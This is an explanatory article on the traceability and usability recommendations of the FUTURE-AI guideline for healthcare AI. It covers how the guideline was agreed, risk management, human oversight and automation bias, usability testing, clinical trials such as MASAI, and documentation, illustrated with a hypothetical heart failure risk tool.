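# The traceability and usability principles of Karim Lekadir's FUTURE-AI guideline for clinical AI

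## What the two principles ask for and how they were agreed

FUTURE-AI is an international guideline for building, testing and running artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare so that patients and clinicians have good reason to trust it. Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues published it in The BMJ, a British medical journal, in February 2025. It has 30 recommendations, grouped under six principles whose initials spell FUTURE (fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability), plus a general group. Eleven of the 30 fall under traceability and usability.

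Traceability means that people can document and monitor an AI tool over its whole life, from development and validation to daily use. This lets clinicians, hospitals, patients, developers and authorities find out how the tool was developed and how well it works now. Usability is the degree to which end users can achieve a clinical goal with the tool efficiently and safely in their real setting. People must be able to operate the tool easily and with few errors, and using it must bring some benefit, such as saving clinicians time or improving patients' health.

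In a hypothetical example, a hospital wants help with emergency patients who have heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs. The physician on duty has to decide which patients need a bed and which could safely go home with adjusted medicines, often at night and without a cardiologist. A team therefore trains a program, the AI model, on the records of past patients. The model uses a patient's age, blood pressure, heart rate, oxygen level and blood tests to calculate the probability that the patient would die or have to come back within seven days of going home. The AI tool is the model together with the screen on which staff enter the values and read the result. The physicians and nurses who use the screen are the end users, and the physician still decides whether to send a patient home.

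Suppose the hospital laboratory changes its blood-test equipment and the readings come out slightly higher. The model's probabilities are now wrong but look as plausible as before, so nobody will notice unless someone is monitoring them. Or suppose the screen takes four minutes to fill in on a crowded night, and the physicians stop opening it, so the model can't help them however accurate it is.

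Some evidence exists for both kinds of failure, though it is uneven. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues, 2021), a first version of the guideline that covered only medical imaging, cites an experiment in which researchers trained three versions of one model on ageing radiology data. All three became significantly inaccurate once the training data were more than eight months old. On disuse, it cites a survey from Australia and New Zealand in which most radiologists expected AI to improve their field, but over 80% of respondents had not yet used it in their daily work. That survey is at least five years old, but uptake is still slow. EP PerMed, a European partnership for personalised medicine, reports on a European Commission study that found slow deployment in clinical practice even where tools are on the market.

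Direct evidence that better usability helps was even scarcer in 2021, so the guideline's first version relied on evidence from ordinary hospital software. In one study, five radiologists tried two successive versions of a system for storing and viewing scans, six months apart. They worked 22% faster and made 30% fewer errors with the second version. The sample was very small, and six months of extra practice may explain part of the gain.

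### Lekadir's role and public statements

Karim Lekadir is a mathematician and computer scientist who directs the Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Lab at the University of Barcelona. He is the first and corresponding author of the BMJ text and its guarantor, which means he takes responsibility for the whole work. He organised the online meetings where the experts resolved their remaining disagreements, and he wrote the manuscript with Martijn Starmans of Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam. Fifteen people conceived the framework and drafted the first recommendations, and a consortium of 117 experts from 50 countries approved the final list.

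Lekadir has argued for both principles in public. "We need to monitor and trace these tools over time," he said before a radiology congress in July 2022, as Nicholls reports in *Building trustworthy AI systems for cancer imaging*. His reason was that AI, unlike other technologies, is "highly dynamic". Many medical models stay exactly as their developers left them, but the data and the people around them change, as with the new laboratory equipment above. In the same interview, Lekadir said that developers had concentrated on accuracy and robustness, which was not enough to make people trust and use a tool. He called the minimal involvement of clinicians a crucial past oversight.

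When the guideline came out, Starmans described it as tackling one of healthcare AI's most critical challenges, "building trust", and hoped it would help more tools move towards clinical practice, according to *New Paper! FUTURE-AI*, an announcement by his research group, BIGR. *Karim Lekadir*, an account of the project by ICREA, the Catalan research institution that employs Lekadir, particularly emphasises involving patients, clinicians and citizens from the very start.

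His best-known attempt to work this way is in Kenya. Sáez (2026), in *The mathematician who uses AI to save mothers and babies in Africa*, describes a tool that lets nurses and midwives with little ultrasound training scan pregnant women using cheap portable devices, while AI helps interpret the images. Pregnant women and religious leaders took part in the project, and the women named the tool Scan Zetu, "our ultrasound". In September 2026 the European Research Council gave Lekadir an award for this engagement. Ioan (2026), in *Karim Lekadir, reconegut als ERC Public Engagement with Research Awards 2026*, reports that the council singled out building trust and choosing culturally suitable channels, such as community meetings.

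Staff in three clinics have used the tool, which its developers designed with the community, to examine more than 1,000 women and have detected complications in more than 300 cases. The figures have no comparison group, though, so they don't show how many of those complications the midwives would have found without it.

### From the 2021 checklist to the 2025 text

The first version of FUTURE-AI grew out of five European research projects on medical imaging. It was a checklist of 55 points, eleven of them on traceability and ten on usability.

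Eight of the eleven traceability points listed things for developers to write down about the model, such as its scope, the origin and preparation of its data, the training process and the validation. All of this would go into a "model passport", a standard file that accompanies the model throughout its life and also states who is responsible for it. Developers were also to add an evaluation of risks and a "traceability tool", software that flags errors and falling performance while the model is in use. Under usability, Lekadir and colleagues (2021) wanted developers to study users' needs, design the interface with radiologists, test it, fit it into existing hospital systems, train the users and keep measuring their satisfaction. They called for at least one workshop with users before development began, and a simulated trial on old cases with at least three radiologists from different sites.

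A year later, in *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a study for the European Parliament, Lekadir, Quaglio and colleagues (2022) separated traceability from explainability, which people easily confuse with it. Traceability makes a tool's development and use transparent, while explainability makes its individual decisions transparent. They also argued that traceability requires more than documentation, and that developers should build live interfaces for surveillance and auditing along with the algorithm. The 2025 text takes the same approach, in that a single recommendation now covers documentation and four of the six under traceability apply only once the tool is in use.

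### How the consortium reached agreement

The consortium used a modified Delphi process, in which experts vote and comment on a list of proposals over several rounds while the organisers revise the list in between. It took 24 months and eight rounds. (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023), in *FUTURE-AI*, the preprint of the same guideline, count seven.)

Six working groups of three experts, one for each principle, reviewed the literature and each proposed six to ten practices. They then removed overlaps and refined the wording, which left 55 draft recommendations. The 2021 checklist has the same number, and the fifteen people whom the BMJ text credits with the first set all signed that checklist, so the two lists are very probably the same or nearly so.

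The consortium then grew to 72 members, who rated each draft recommendation in an online survey on a five-step scale from "absolutely essential" to "not important at all". The organisers kept drafts with more than 90% agreement for further discussion, merged some and discarded those that drew heavy criticism. This left 22 recommendations and 16 points of contention. In the next round, the experts widened the scope from imaging to all of healthcare, and the list grew to 30, partly through six new recommendations in the general group. They then refined the wording and rated how strongly each recommendation should apply.

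Next, 44 new experts reviewed the recommendations. They included patient advocates, social scientists and regulatory specialists, with more members from Africa, Latin America and Asia. When they disagreed on a recommendation, it was usually because they had misread it or found it unclear. The members worked through the remaining disagreements in four online meetings in June 2023 and dropped, among other things, a proposal for third-party clinical evaluation. In the final vote, the consortium of 117 approved every recommendation, each with less than 5% disagreement. Most of the remaining dissent was about how strongly to recommend something.

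This is good evidence that people from medicine, computer science, law and ethics can read the recommendations, understand them in roughly the same way and find them reasonable, but it is no evidence that tools which follow them harm fewer patients or are used more widely. Showing that would require comparing such tools with others that do not follow the recommendations, which a Delphi process does not do. Lekadir and colleagues argue in the BMJ that early adoption may save money because changing a finished tool is expensive. That seems plausible to me from an engineering standpoint, but they offer no measurements.

 

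The Delphi procedure also produces some of the agreement, because organisers remove or reword whatever people object to and the list drifts towards statements that few would oppose, such as calls for documentation. Only some of the 44 outside reviewers went on to join the consortium. If the critics among them were less inclined to join, the final vote overstates the agreement. Patients had no direct part in the work, which the BMJ paper attributes to a lack of dedicated funding. This is awkward for the usability principle, since the same paper counts patients among the end users whom developers should consult early.

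### The eleven recommendations and their ratings

The experts rated each recommendation twice, once for proof-of-concept tools and once for deployable tools. The heart failure team's model is a proof-of-concept tool while the team is running it on old records to see whether the prediction is feasible. It counts as deployable, and the stricter ratings apply, once the team intends physicians to act on the result.

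| Phase | Recommendation | Principle | Proof-of-concept tool | Deployable tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Define intended use and user requirements | Usability 1 | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Design | Manage risks throughout the tool's life | Traceability 1 | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Development | Set up human-AI interaction and human oversight | Usability 2 | Recommended | Highly recommended |
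| Evaluation | Test user experience with independent end users | Usability 4 | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Evaluation | Evaluate clinical utility and safety | Usability 5 | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Evaluation | Provide technical and clinical documentation | Traceability 2 | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Deployment | Train the end users | Usability 3 | Recommended | Highly recommended |
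| Deployment | Control the quality of inputs and outputs | Traceability 3 | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Deployment | Audit and update the tool periodically | Traceability 4 | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Deployment | Log how people use the tool | Traceability 5 | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Deployment | Establish governance | Traceability 6 | Recommended | Highly recommended |

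All eleven recommendations are rated "highly recommended" for deployable tools, but only documentation and user requirements have that rating for proof-of-concept tools. The experts wanted to leave researchers some flexibility while they explore what a tool can do. That is reasonable for logging and governance, since there is nothing yet to log or govern. The weaker rating is harder to justify for risk management, which belongs to the design phase. A research team that takes the rating as permission to skip it will have to reconstruct its early choices later if the tool moves toward clinical use.

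The recommendations mention techniques and figures only as examples, such as a risk review every six months or an annual audit. In the survey of 72 experts, the most criticised draft recommendations were mainly those that prescribed a specific method, and the organisers discarded them. In the BMJ, Lekadir and colleagues justify this by saying that the guideline has to apply to fields as different as radiology, genomics and mobile health, and that the standards for some recommendations don't exist yet or are still changing.

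Teams must therefore set their own thresholds. The heart failure team knows that it should audit its tool, but it has to decide how far accuracy may fall before it withdraws the tool, and how many physicians must try the screen before anyone uses it for a real patient. Another hospital could choose looser limits and claim just as validly to follow FUTURE-AI. Anyone judging such a claim needs to know which limits the team chose and why.

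## Setting user requirements, listing risks and designing human oversight

The heart failure team has to make many of these choices before it trains a model. It starts with Usability 1, the recommendation on user requirements. Lekadir and colleagues want developers to consult early with clinical experts, end users and other stakeholders, such as data managers and administrators, about the tool's purpose and its users' needs. FUTURE-AI divides this work into six operations.

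The team starts by defining the clinical need and the tool's goal. Here the need is help deciding whether to send a patient home, and the goal is to predict the patient's seven-day risk. "Predicting heart failure" would be too vague. The team then names the end users, here physicians and nurses, and chooses the inputs. A blood test that takes three hours is a poor input for a decision that physicians make after two, even if it would make the model more accurate. The team also decides on functions and interface, such as whether to show an explanation and a measure of uncertainty alongside the probability. It sets requirements for human oversight, such as letting physicians correct a mistyped value by hand. Lastly, it adapts all this to users' roles, ages and digital literacy. For example, a nurse who enters values for forty patients a night needs a faster screen than a physician who opens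 the tool twice.

Developers should also look for human factors that could affect how people use the tool. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

### Workflow fit and majority voting

In the 2023 preprint, Lekadir and colleagues asked for little more than this. In the BMJ version, they added that developers should pay special attention to how the tool fits the current clinical workflow and interacts with other support tools. They also suggested majority voting among stakeholders.

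To fit the workflow of an emergency department, the tool should read the blood pressure from the hospital record if nurses already type it there. This would save part of the four minutes that made physicians give up on the screen. The result also has to appear before the physician has told the patient about going home. Interaction with other tools is easier to overlook. For example, the hospital may already have an alarm for severe infection that reacts to low blood pressure. Because the heart failure tool uses the same blood pressure, one incorrect reading can set off both, and a physician may take the two warnings as independent confirmation of each other.

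Developers are unlikely to find such things by themselves. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on a result within their existing workflow, while the AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. Sixteen interviews from one country can't show how common this difference is, but they suggest that the contents of a requirements list will depend on who writes it.

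Lekadir and colleagues suggest that diverse stakeholders could decide by majority vote which clinical issues matter most, so that the tool is broadly applicable and doesn't just reflect individual preferences. This is a sensible protection against a senior specialist who wants a tool built to personal taste. But every vote counts equally, no matter how much the voter has to lose. Suppose twelve physicians, six nurses, two managers and three patients vote on the tool's main purpose. If the staff choose freeing beds sooner, as they may well do, and the patients choose not missing anyone who will get worse at home, the patients will lose by 20 to 3 even though they bear the risk.

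Lekadir and colleagues write only that voting "might help", and they propose it for choosing issues, not for settling safety requirements. A team could stay within those limits by using the vote to rank people's wishes and recording every harm that any group raises in the risk management file, regardless of the vote. A team can also reach a common list by revising a draft. *Integrating participatory research and literature review* describes a project on AI for heart failure care in which engineers drafted requirements from the literature and from an online workshop with patient representatives, clinicians and experts on ethics, law and social issues. A multidisciplinary team then revised the draft several times until it had 25 requirements. Revision gives a minority more chance to explain an objection than voting does, but it also gives more power to whoever edits the text.

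Neither method helps people who don't attend or don't speak up. For *Patient Engagement Strategies and Challenges in Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Heaney-Huls and Dullabh (2026) interviewed researchers from 12 federally funded US projects. They found that some populations were under-represented, that patients took limited part in group design sessions, and that project staff struggled to turn what patients told them into design changes.

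### A co-design pilot with heart failure patients

Lekadir's group has since tried giving patients more say in designing a tool very close to the invented one. For *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design*, Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues (2026) worked with 11 people with heart failure. The tool was to predict risk in emergency patients to help decide whether they could go home. The participants first took an online course and attended a webinar on AI. They then attended a two-day workshop with five sessions organised around the design-phase principles of FUTURE-AI, and ended by designing their own ideal tool.

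Two groups of patients, working separately, each redesigned the researchers' clinician tool for patients to use. They wanted it to consider the whole person as well as the acute test results, and to describe risk in words with clear next steps instead of a number. They also wanted it to withhold predictions the model could not make reliably, and to let patients choose how much explanation they saw. Because the prediction was about their own death, they included emotional safeguards.

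This challenges the way most teams would carry out Usability 1. The heart failure team wrote down "physicians and nurses" as end users within minutes, and would probably have asked patients only about the wording of a leaflet. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the question of whom the tool is for as open. In a mixed vote of patients and clinicians, the patients' version would quite possibly have lost. The patients' preference also creates a conflict for the team to resolve, since a physician comparing two patients for the last bed may well want the number that the patients found frightening. The team might resolve it by using the same model with separate screens for physicians and patients.

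Still, the study is small, and 11 people who volunteer for a course and a two-day workshop are unlikely to resemble the average emergency patient, who may be frail, frightened or unable to read the screen. All the participants had the same preparation and session structure, which makes the agreement between the two groups weaker evidence. FUTURE-AI covers explanation and uncertainty, so the workshop's structure may have led both groups to those features. The study also doesn't show whether a tool built to this design would lead to better decisions. The patients pointed out that one workshop is not enough, and that funding and rules often keep patients' ideas out of the finished tool.

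The European Society of Cardiology reports that a larger heart failure project engaged more than 200 stakeholders in its first two years, and that clinicians and patients at five clinical sites are now commenting on an early version of its risk prediction tool. Returning to the same sites with a working version is closer to what the 11 patients asked for, but comments on a finished screen come too late to change who the tool is for.

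### Building the risk management file

Under Traceability 1, the development team should list what could go wrong and keep the list up to date for as long as the tool exists. Lekadir and colleagues say the team should be "multidisciplinary", a word that doesn't appear in the preprint. The word matters because a programmer may think of corrupted data, while a nurse may think of a colleague who borrows someone else's login.

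The team first identifies clinical, technical, ethical and societal risks, such as worse predictions for an under-represented group, and operational risks, which come from how people use the tool. Staff may misuse it because they lack training or ignore the instructions. Someone other than the intended user may operate it, such as a technician instead of a physician, or staff may use it on patients it was not designed for. The team then estimates the likelihood and consequences of each risk and ranks the risks by priority. It chooses measures to take during development, such as correcting a bias in the data, and others to take once the tool is in use, such as warning the user, shutting the tool down or relying on human judgment alone. It also decides how to monitor the risks, using sources such as complaints and logs. The team records all of this in the risk management file.

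For the heart failure tool, four rows of the file might look like this:

| Risk | Likelihood | Consequence | Measure | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: staff copy an old blood pressure from the ambulance sheet | Likely | One patient's probability is slightly off | The screen requires the time of the reading and rejects old ones | Monthly comparison of 50 entries with patient records |
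| Wrong user: a nurse sends a patient home on the result alone | Possible | A patient gets worse at home without having seen a physician | The result appears only after a physician logs in | Check of who opened each result |
| Wrong patient: the patient is on dialysis, and the training records contain no such patients | Possible | The probability has no basis, and a patient in danger may go home | The screen asks about dialysis and then withholds the result | Quarterly count of dialysis patients who received a result |
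| New laboratory equipment raises the readings | Rare | Every probability is off, and several patients in danger may go home | The laboratory warns the team, which switches the tool off until it has tested it | Weekly average of the readings |

The wrong-user row matters because the operator can make a large difference to the results. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients by ultrasound with help from an AI model. The model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, because the angle and pressure of the probe change the image the model receives. Five patients are very few, and typing in a blood pressure takes less skill than holding a probe. Even so, a team that lets new staff groups use its tool should expect different results.

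The guideline gives the least help with ranking risks. It offers four likelihood labels (very likely, likely, possible and rare) without defining how often an event must happen to fit each one. If the hospital sees 5,000 such patients a year and "rare" means one in 1,000, a rare event happens five times a year. Another team may use the same word for something it expects once a decade. For consequences, Lekadir and colleagues list kinds of harm, such as patient harm, discrimination and reidentification, but they give no severity scale and no rule for combining likelihood and consequence.

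That gap can change what a team works on first. Suppose the heart failure team scores likelihood from 1 (rare) to 4 (very likely) and severity from 1 to 4, then multiplies the two. Old blood pressure readings get 3 × 2 = 6 and the new laboratory equipment gets 1 × 4 = 4, so the team deals with the readings first. A hospital that always starts with risks that could kill several patients would begin with the laboratory equipment. The file should state the scoring rule along with the scores.

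Even a good rule for scoring risks would not settle every case, because a measure that reduces one risk can increase another. Lekadir and colleagues give the example of collecting personal attributes such as ethnicity. The team needs this data to check whether the model treats groups differently, but collecting it could make patients easier to identify if the data leaked. The team has to weigh the two harms and record the reasons for its choice.

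### Designing human oversight

Many of the measures in the file rely on a person noticing that something is wrong, and Usability 2 is meant to make that possible. Lekadir and colleagues ask developers to build interfaces through which end users can run the model, label input data in a standard way, and verify both the inputs and the results. In the heart failure tool, the screen could show each input value and its time of measurement next to the result, and mark a blood pressure of 12 as a probable typing error. It could also show how uncertain the probability is. A feedback button would let physicians report odd results to the people who maintain the tool.

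Users must also be able to overrule the prediction. This requirement appears in the main text of the recommendation but not in its table of practical steps. The closest items in the table are quality control by the user and the feedback interface. A team that works only from the table could build a tool that lets physicians give feedback on a result but not record a different decision.

The BMJ text also has a passage, absent from the preprint, on fitting oversight to the particular use, since regulations, the benefits of automation and patients' preferences all vary. How well a person can check the model's output varies too. A radiologist can see whether a model has outlined the heart correctly on a scan, but a physician can't see whether "8% risk within seven days" is wrong, because the outcome isn't known until a week later. The physician can check the inputs and compare the result with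 their own impression of the patient, but that is a much weaker check than the radiologist's, even though both are called "human oversight".

The benefit of human oversight depends on how accurately physicians judge the tool's recommendations. Suppose the tool recommends either a bed or discharge for 1,000 patients and is wrong in 100 cases. The physicians overrule 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations, but also 45 of the 900 right ones. They miss 40 errors and introduce 45, so their review reduces the total only from 100 to 85.

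Let *e* be the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that physicians overrule, and *w* the share of right outputs that they overrule. The share of wrong final decisions is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. Oversight reduces errors only if *c*/*w* exceeds (1 − *e*)/*e*. With a tool that is wrong in 10% of cases, physicians must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one. Here they are twelve times as likely (60% against 5%), so their oversight reduces errors slightly.

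Overruling is less likely to reduce total errors when the tool is more accurate. If the developers bring the tool's errors down to 40 in 1,000 and physicians keep overruling it at the same rates, the physicians will correct 24 errors and introduce 48, raising the total from 40 to 64. Overruling can still be worthwhile, because the two kinds of error differ in severity. If most of the new errors keep patients in hospital for an unnecessary night, and most of the corrected ones would have led to patients dying at home, the oversight is well worth having. The team should therefore count corrected and introduced errors separately.

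### How well clinicians catch wrong advice

Measured rates can be much worse than those in the example. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, 21 short fictional cases each. Every case came with an AI recommendation to accept or reject. The clinicians reported less trust in the wrong recommendations on average, but they accepted 374 of the 748 (50%). They also rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16%).

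At those rates, a tool that made 100 errors in 1,000 cases would end up with about 198 after clinicians reviewed its advice, and oversight would reduce errors only if the tool were wrong in more than about a quarter of cases. Clinicians reduced errors in the experiment because over half of the advice was wrong. That high error rate is also the main reason not to apply the rates directly to a hospital. The participants learned after each case whether the advice had been right, so they had good reason to become suspicious. People who work with a mostly reliable tool would probably reject less of its good advice, and perhaps less of its bad advice too. The participants also came from a paid online panel that did not verify their qualifications. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, but leaving these out still gives about 170 errors.

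*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a milder effect among specialists. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct first judgment for wrong AI advice. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger. The experts also relied more on the AI when they were short of time, which is a concern if the tool is meant for busy nights.

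Training and experience only partly protect clinicians from automation bias. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked on six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct advice, though part of that gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which compared radiologists with different levels of experience. When the supposed AI suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. No cardiologist is there at night, so the people overseeing the heart failure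 tool then will often be those least able to correct it.

There is less evidence from real care, but it is somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with notes by those who did not. The researchers could not tell the two sets apart, so the physicians were evidently not copying the assessments wholesale. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong, which are the ones that matter for oversight.

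Interface design can have some effect on human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants on an annotation task, in which people corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra effort. If a physician can accept a recommendation with one click but has to fill in a form to overrule it, the design encourages acceptance. Both should take about the same effort, with any explanation for overruling optional or very short.

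The thyroid review also recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision. Once the heart failure team knows how the patients fared, it could use these records to work out its own figures for *c* and *w*. However, the recording adds a step to a busy night, which conflicts with workflow fit. The physicians may tolerate no more than one tap for "bed" or "home" before the result appears.

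## Testing the tool with clinicians, documenting it and training its users

The heart failure team can only find out whether an extra tap is too much by watching physicians and nurses use the tool. Under Usability 4, Lekadir and colleagues ask developers to test in real settings and within the local workflow, with users who differ in sex, gender, age, clinical role, digital proficiency and disability. A session in a quiet meeting room would miss many of the problems that arise in an emergency department at night. For example, a nurse may stop typing to help a patient, and a colleague may then finish the entry from memory. The range of users matters too, because a colour-blind physician, for instance, may not notice that the screen marks an implausible blood pressure in red.

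Lekadir and colleagues want the tests to cover user satisfaction, the time a diagnosis takes with and without the tool, and the average time new users need to become competent. Developers should also look at human factors such as confidence and automation bias.

The team should time the whole decision, not just the use of the tool. The tool may take one minute to use and save three minutes of searching through old results, but physicians lose that saving if they then phone a colleague about every surprising probability. To measure competency, the team could count how many practice patients a new nurse has to enter before completing ten in a row without a mistake.

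A test with more users is more likely to reveal uncommon problems. Suppose one user in twenty misreads the result as the patient's chance of staying well. A test with five users has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of including anyone who makes this mistake. With 30 users the chance is 79%.

### What a satisfaction score measures

Lekadir and colleagues give the System Usability Scale as an example of a satisfaction questionnaire. It has ten statements, which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five are positive (for instance, that the system is easy to use) and five are negative (that it is needlessly complex). To calculate the score, the team subtracts 1 from each positive statement's rating and subtracts each negative statement's rating from 5. Each statement then contributes 0 to 4 points, and the team multiplies the sum by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100.

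A physician who rates every positive statement 4 and every negative statement 2 contributes 5 × (4 − 1) + 5 × (5 − 2) = 30 points, which are multiplied by 2.5 to give a score of 75. This score is not a percentage of satisfied users or completed tasks. An average of 75 can also hide a problem in one group. For example, if ten physicians give the tool a score of 85 and five nurses give it 55, the average is 75, but the nurses may enter most of the values.

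A high score doesn't show that the tool is safe, because none of the ten statements is about whether the results are correct. If new laboratory equipment makes every probability inaccurate, the screen is still just as easy to use and the score probably stays the same. Some safety measures may even lower the score. Asking about dialysis and requiring the time of each blood pressure reading make the screen more tiresome to use, so a team that cares only about its score has a reason to remove both questions. The team should therefore also count errors, and include some simulated patients for whom the tool gives wrong advice.

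### Comparing the tool with current care

Even a tool that people use quickly and correctly may not improve care. Under Usability 5, developers should compare the tool with the current standard of care and show a benefit for patients, clinicians or the health organisation, such as earlier diagnosis, higher productivity or lower costs. One kind of benefit is enough, so a tool that only saves money can qualify. Developers should also show that the tool does not harm individuals or particular groups, and Lekadir and colleagues suggest a randomised trial for this.

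One of the largest such trials is MASAI, in which Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI model first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

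The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises the trial's earlier results. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found no fall in cancer detection and a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

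The trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, took longer to measure. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI. The upper end of the confidence interval is 18% higher, so AI-supported reading was no worse by this standard. The trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes 1.

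Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. On these figures, most of the extra cancers would not have been found before the next screening or within the two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and treating them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm. The position paper favours the more hopeful reading because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up, including deaths from breast cancer, is needed to settle the question.

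MASAI still meets the requirements of Usability 5 better than almost any other study of medical AI. It compared the tool with ordinary practice, showed a clear benefit for the organisation and checked for harm to patients. The saving depends on the setting, though, because a hospital where one radiologist already reads each mammogram has no second reading to cut.

The heart failure team could run a smaller trial. A physician who saw the tool's results for some patients might apply what they learned to others, so the team could switch the tool on and off in randomly chosen weeks. Suppose 8% of patients now die or come back within seven days, and the tool would reduce this to 6%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 2,550 patients in each group, and somewhat more because patients in the same week tend to resemble each other.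 A hospital with 5,000 such patients a year could finish in little more than a year. Detecting a fall in deaths alone from 1% to 0.8% would require about 35,000 patients in each group and take the same hospital 14 years.

Few developers have produced evidence of this kind. HealthDay reports that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 1,357 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to December 2025. They could link only 2.5% of the devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. Only three studies measured outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The researchers may have missed some trials that were unregistered or used a different product name, but probably too few to change the overall finding.

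### Who should carry out the evaluation

The consortium dropped its proposal for third-party clinical evaluation because members considered it impractical at scale, especially where resources are limited. Its final recommendations still call for testing user experience with "independent end users". Lekadir and colleagues don't define the term, but it presumably means people who had no part in building the tool. A physician who helped design the screen already knows what each field means and will make fewer mistakes than a colleague who is new to it.

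Recruiting independent users to try the tool is a much weaker safeguard than having independent evaluators run the test. The heart failure team could recruit thirty physicians who have never seen the tool and still choose easy cases, stop the test when the results look good or leave a bad result unpublished. Developers have a reason to do this if their funding or sales depend on the outcome.

MASAI partly supports both sides. A cancer charity and public bodies paid for it, so a large evaluation need not depend on a manufacturer's money. But it required over 100,000 women and years of follow-up, and no small hospital could repeat that for every tool it uses. A strict rule requiring third-party evaluation might leave such hospitals with no AI tools, or with tools that nobody had tested on their patients. I think the consortium was right not to demand outside evaluation everywhere, but it could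 have demanded it for tools that companies sell to many hospitals, because one evaluation of such a tool can protect far more patients. For a local tool, the team could publish its analysis plan in advance and have someone outside the team judge the outcomes without knowing which patients' physicians had used the tool.

According to epocrates, Abulibdeh and colleagues propose tests on representative past data before clearance, prospective studies in the clinical workflow around the time of clearance and multicentre outcome trials afterwards. They also want hospitals to vet tools against local standards, much as they do when deciding which medicines to stock.

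Health technology assessment (HTA) already provides some outside scrutiny. It examines the medical, social, economic and ethical effects of a treatment or device, and European HTA agencies use it to advise on which technologies health systems should pay for. Their most widely used framework, the HTA Core Model, has nine domains, including safety, clinical effectiveness, costs, organisation and law. *ESR Essentials* (Kemper, Erenstein and colleagues, 2024), which Starmans co-wrote, argues that this model falls short for radiology AI and that FUTURE-AI can fill some of the gaps. For example, involving users, as the guideline emphasises, can reveal costs and benefits for each group that a general economic analysis would miss.

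Kemper and colleagues also recommend starting the assessment at the design stage with rough estimates and updating them as evidence arrives. They rate the evidence for this as low, but an early estimate takes little work. Suppose physicians admit 3,000 of the hospital's 5,000 heart failure patients each year, and the tool would let 5% of those 3,000 go home safely instead of staying three nights. That would save 450 bed nights a year. If maintaining the tool and training staff would cost more than those nights are worth, the team needs another benefit to justify building it.

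### Writing the documentation

The results of these tests go into the documentation, which Traceability 2 covers. Lekadir and colleagues suggest four documents: a leaflet, a technical document, a publication and a risk management file. They name the intended readers of the first two. The natural readers of the publication are researchers and hospitals comparing tools, and the natural readers of the risk management file are the team and its auditors.

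| Document | Readers | Contents | Example for the heart failure tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information leaflet | Patients, other citizens and healthcare professionals | Intended use, risks and instructions | A warning not to use the tool for patients on dialysis |
| Technical document | Developers, health organisations and regulators | Model settings, data, test results, limitations, audits and updates | The laboratory equipment behind the training data |
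| Scientific publication | Researchers and hospitals comparing tools | Methods and results, following a reporting standard for AI studies | The number of patients in the trial and how many died |
| Risk management file | The team and its auditors | Risks, measures and monitoring | The plan for a change of laboratory equipment |

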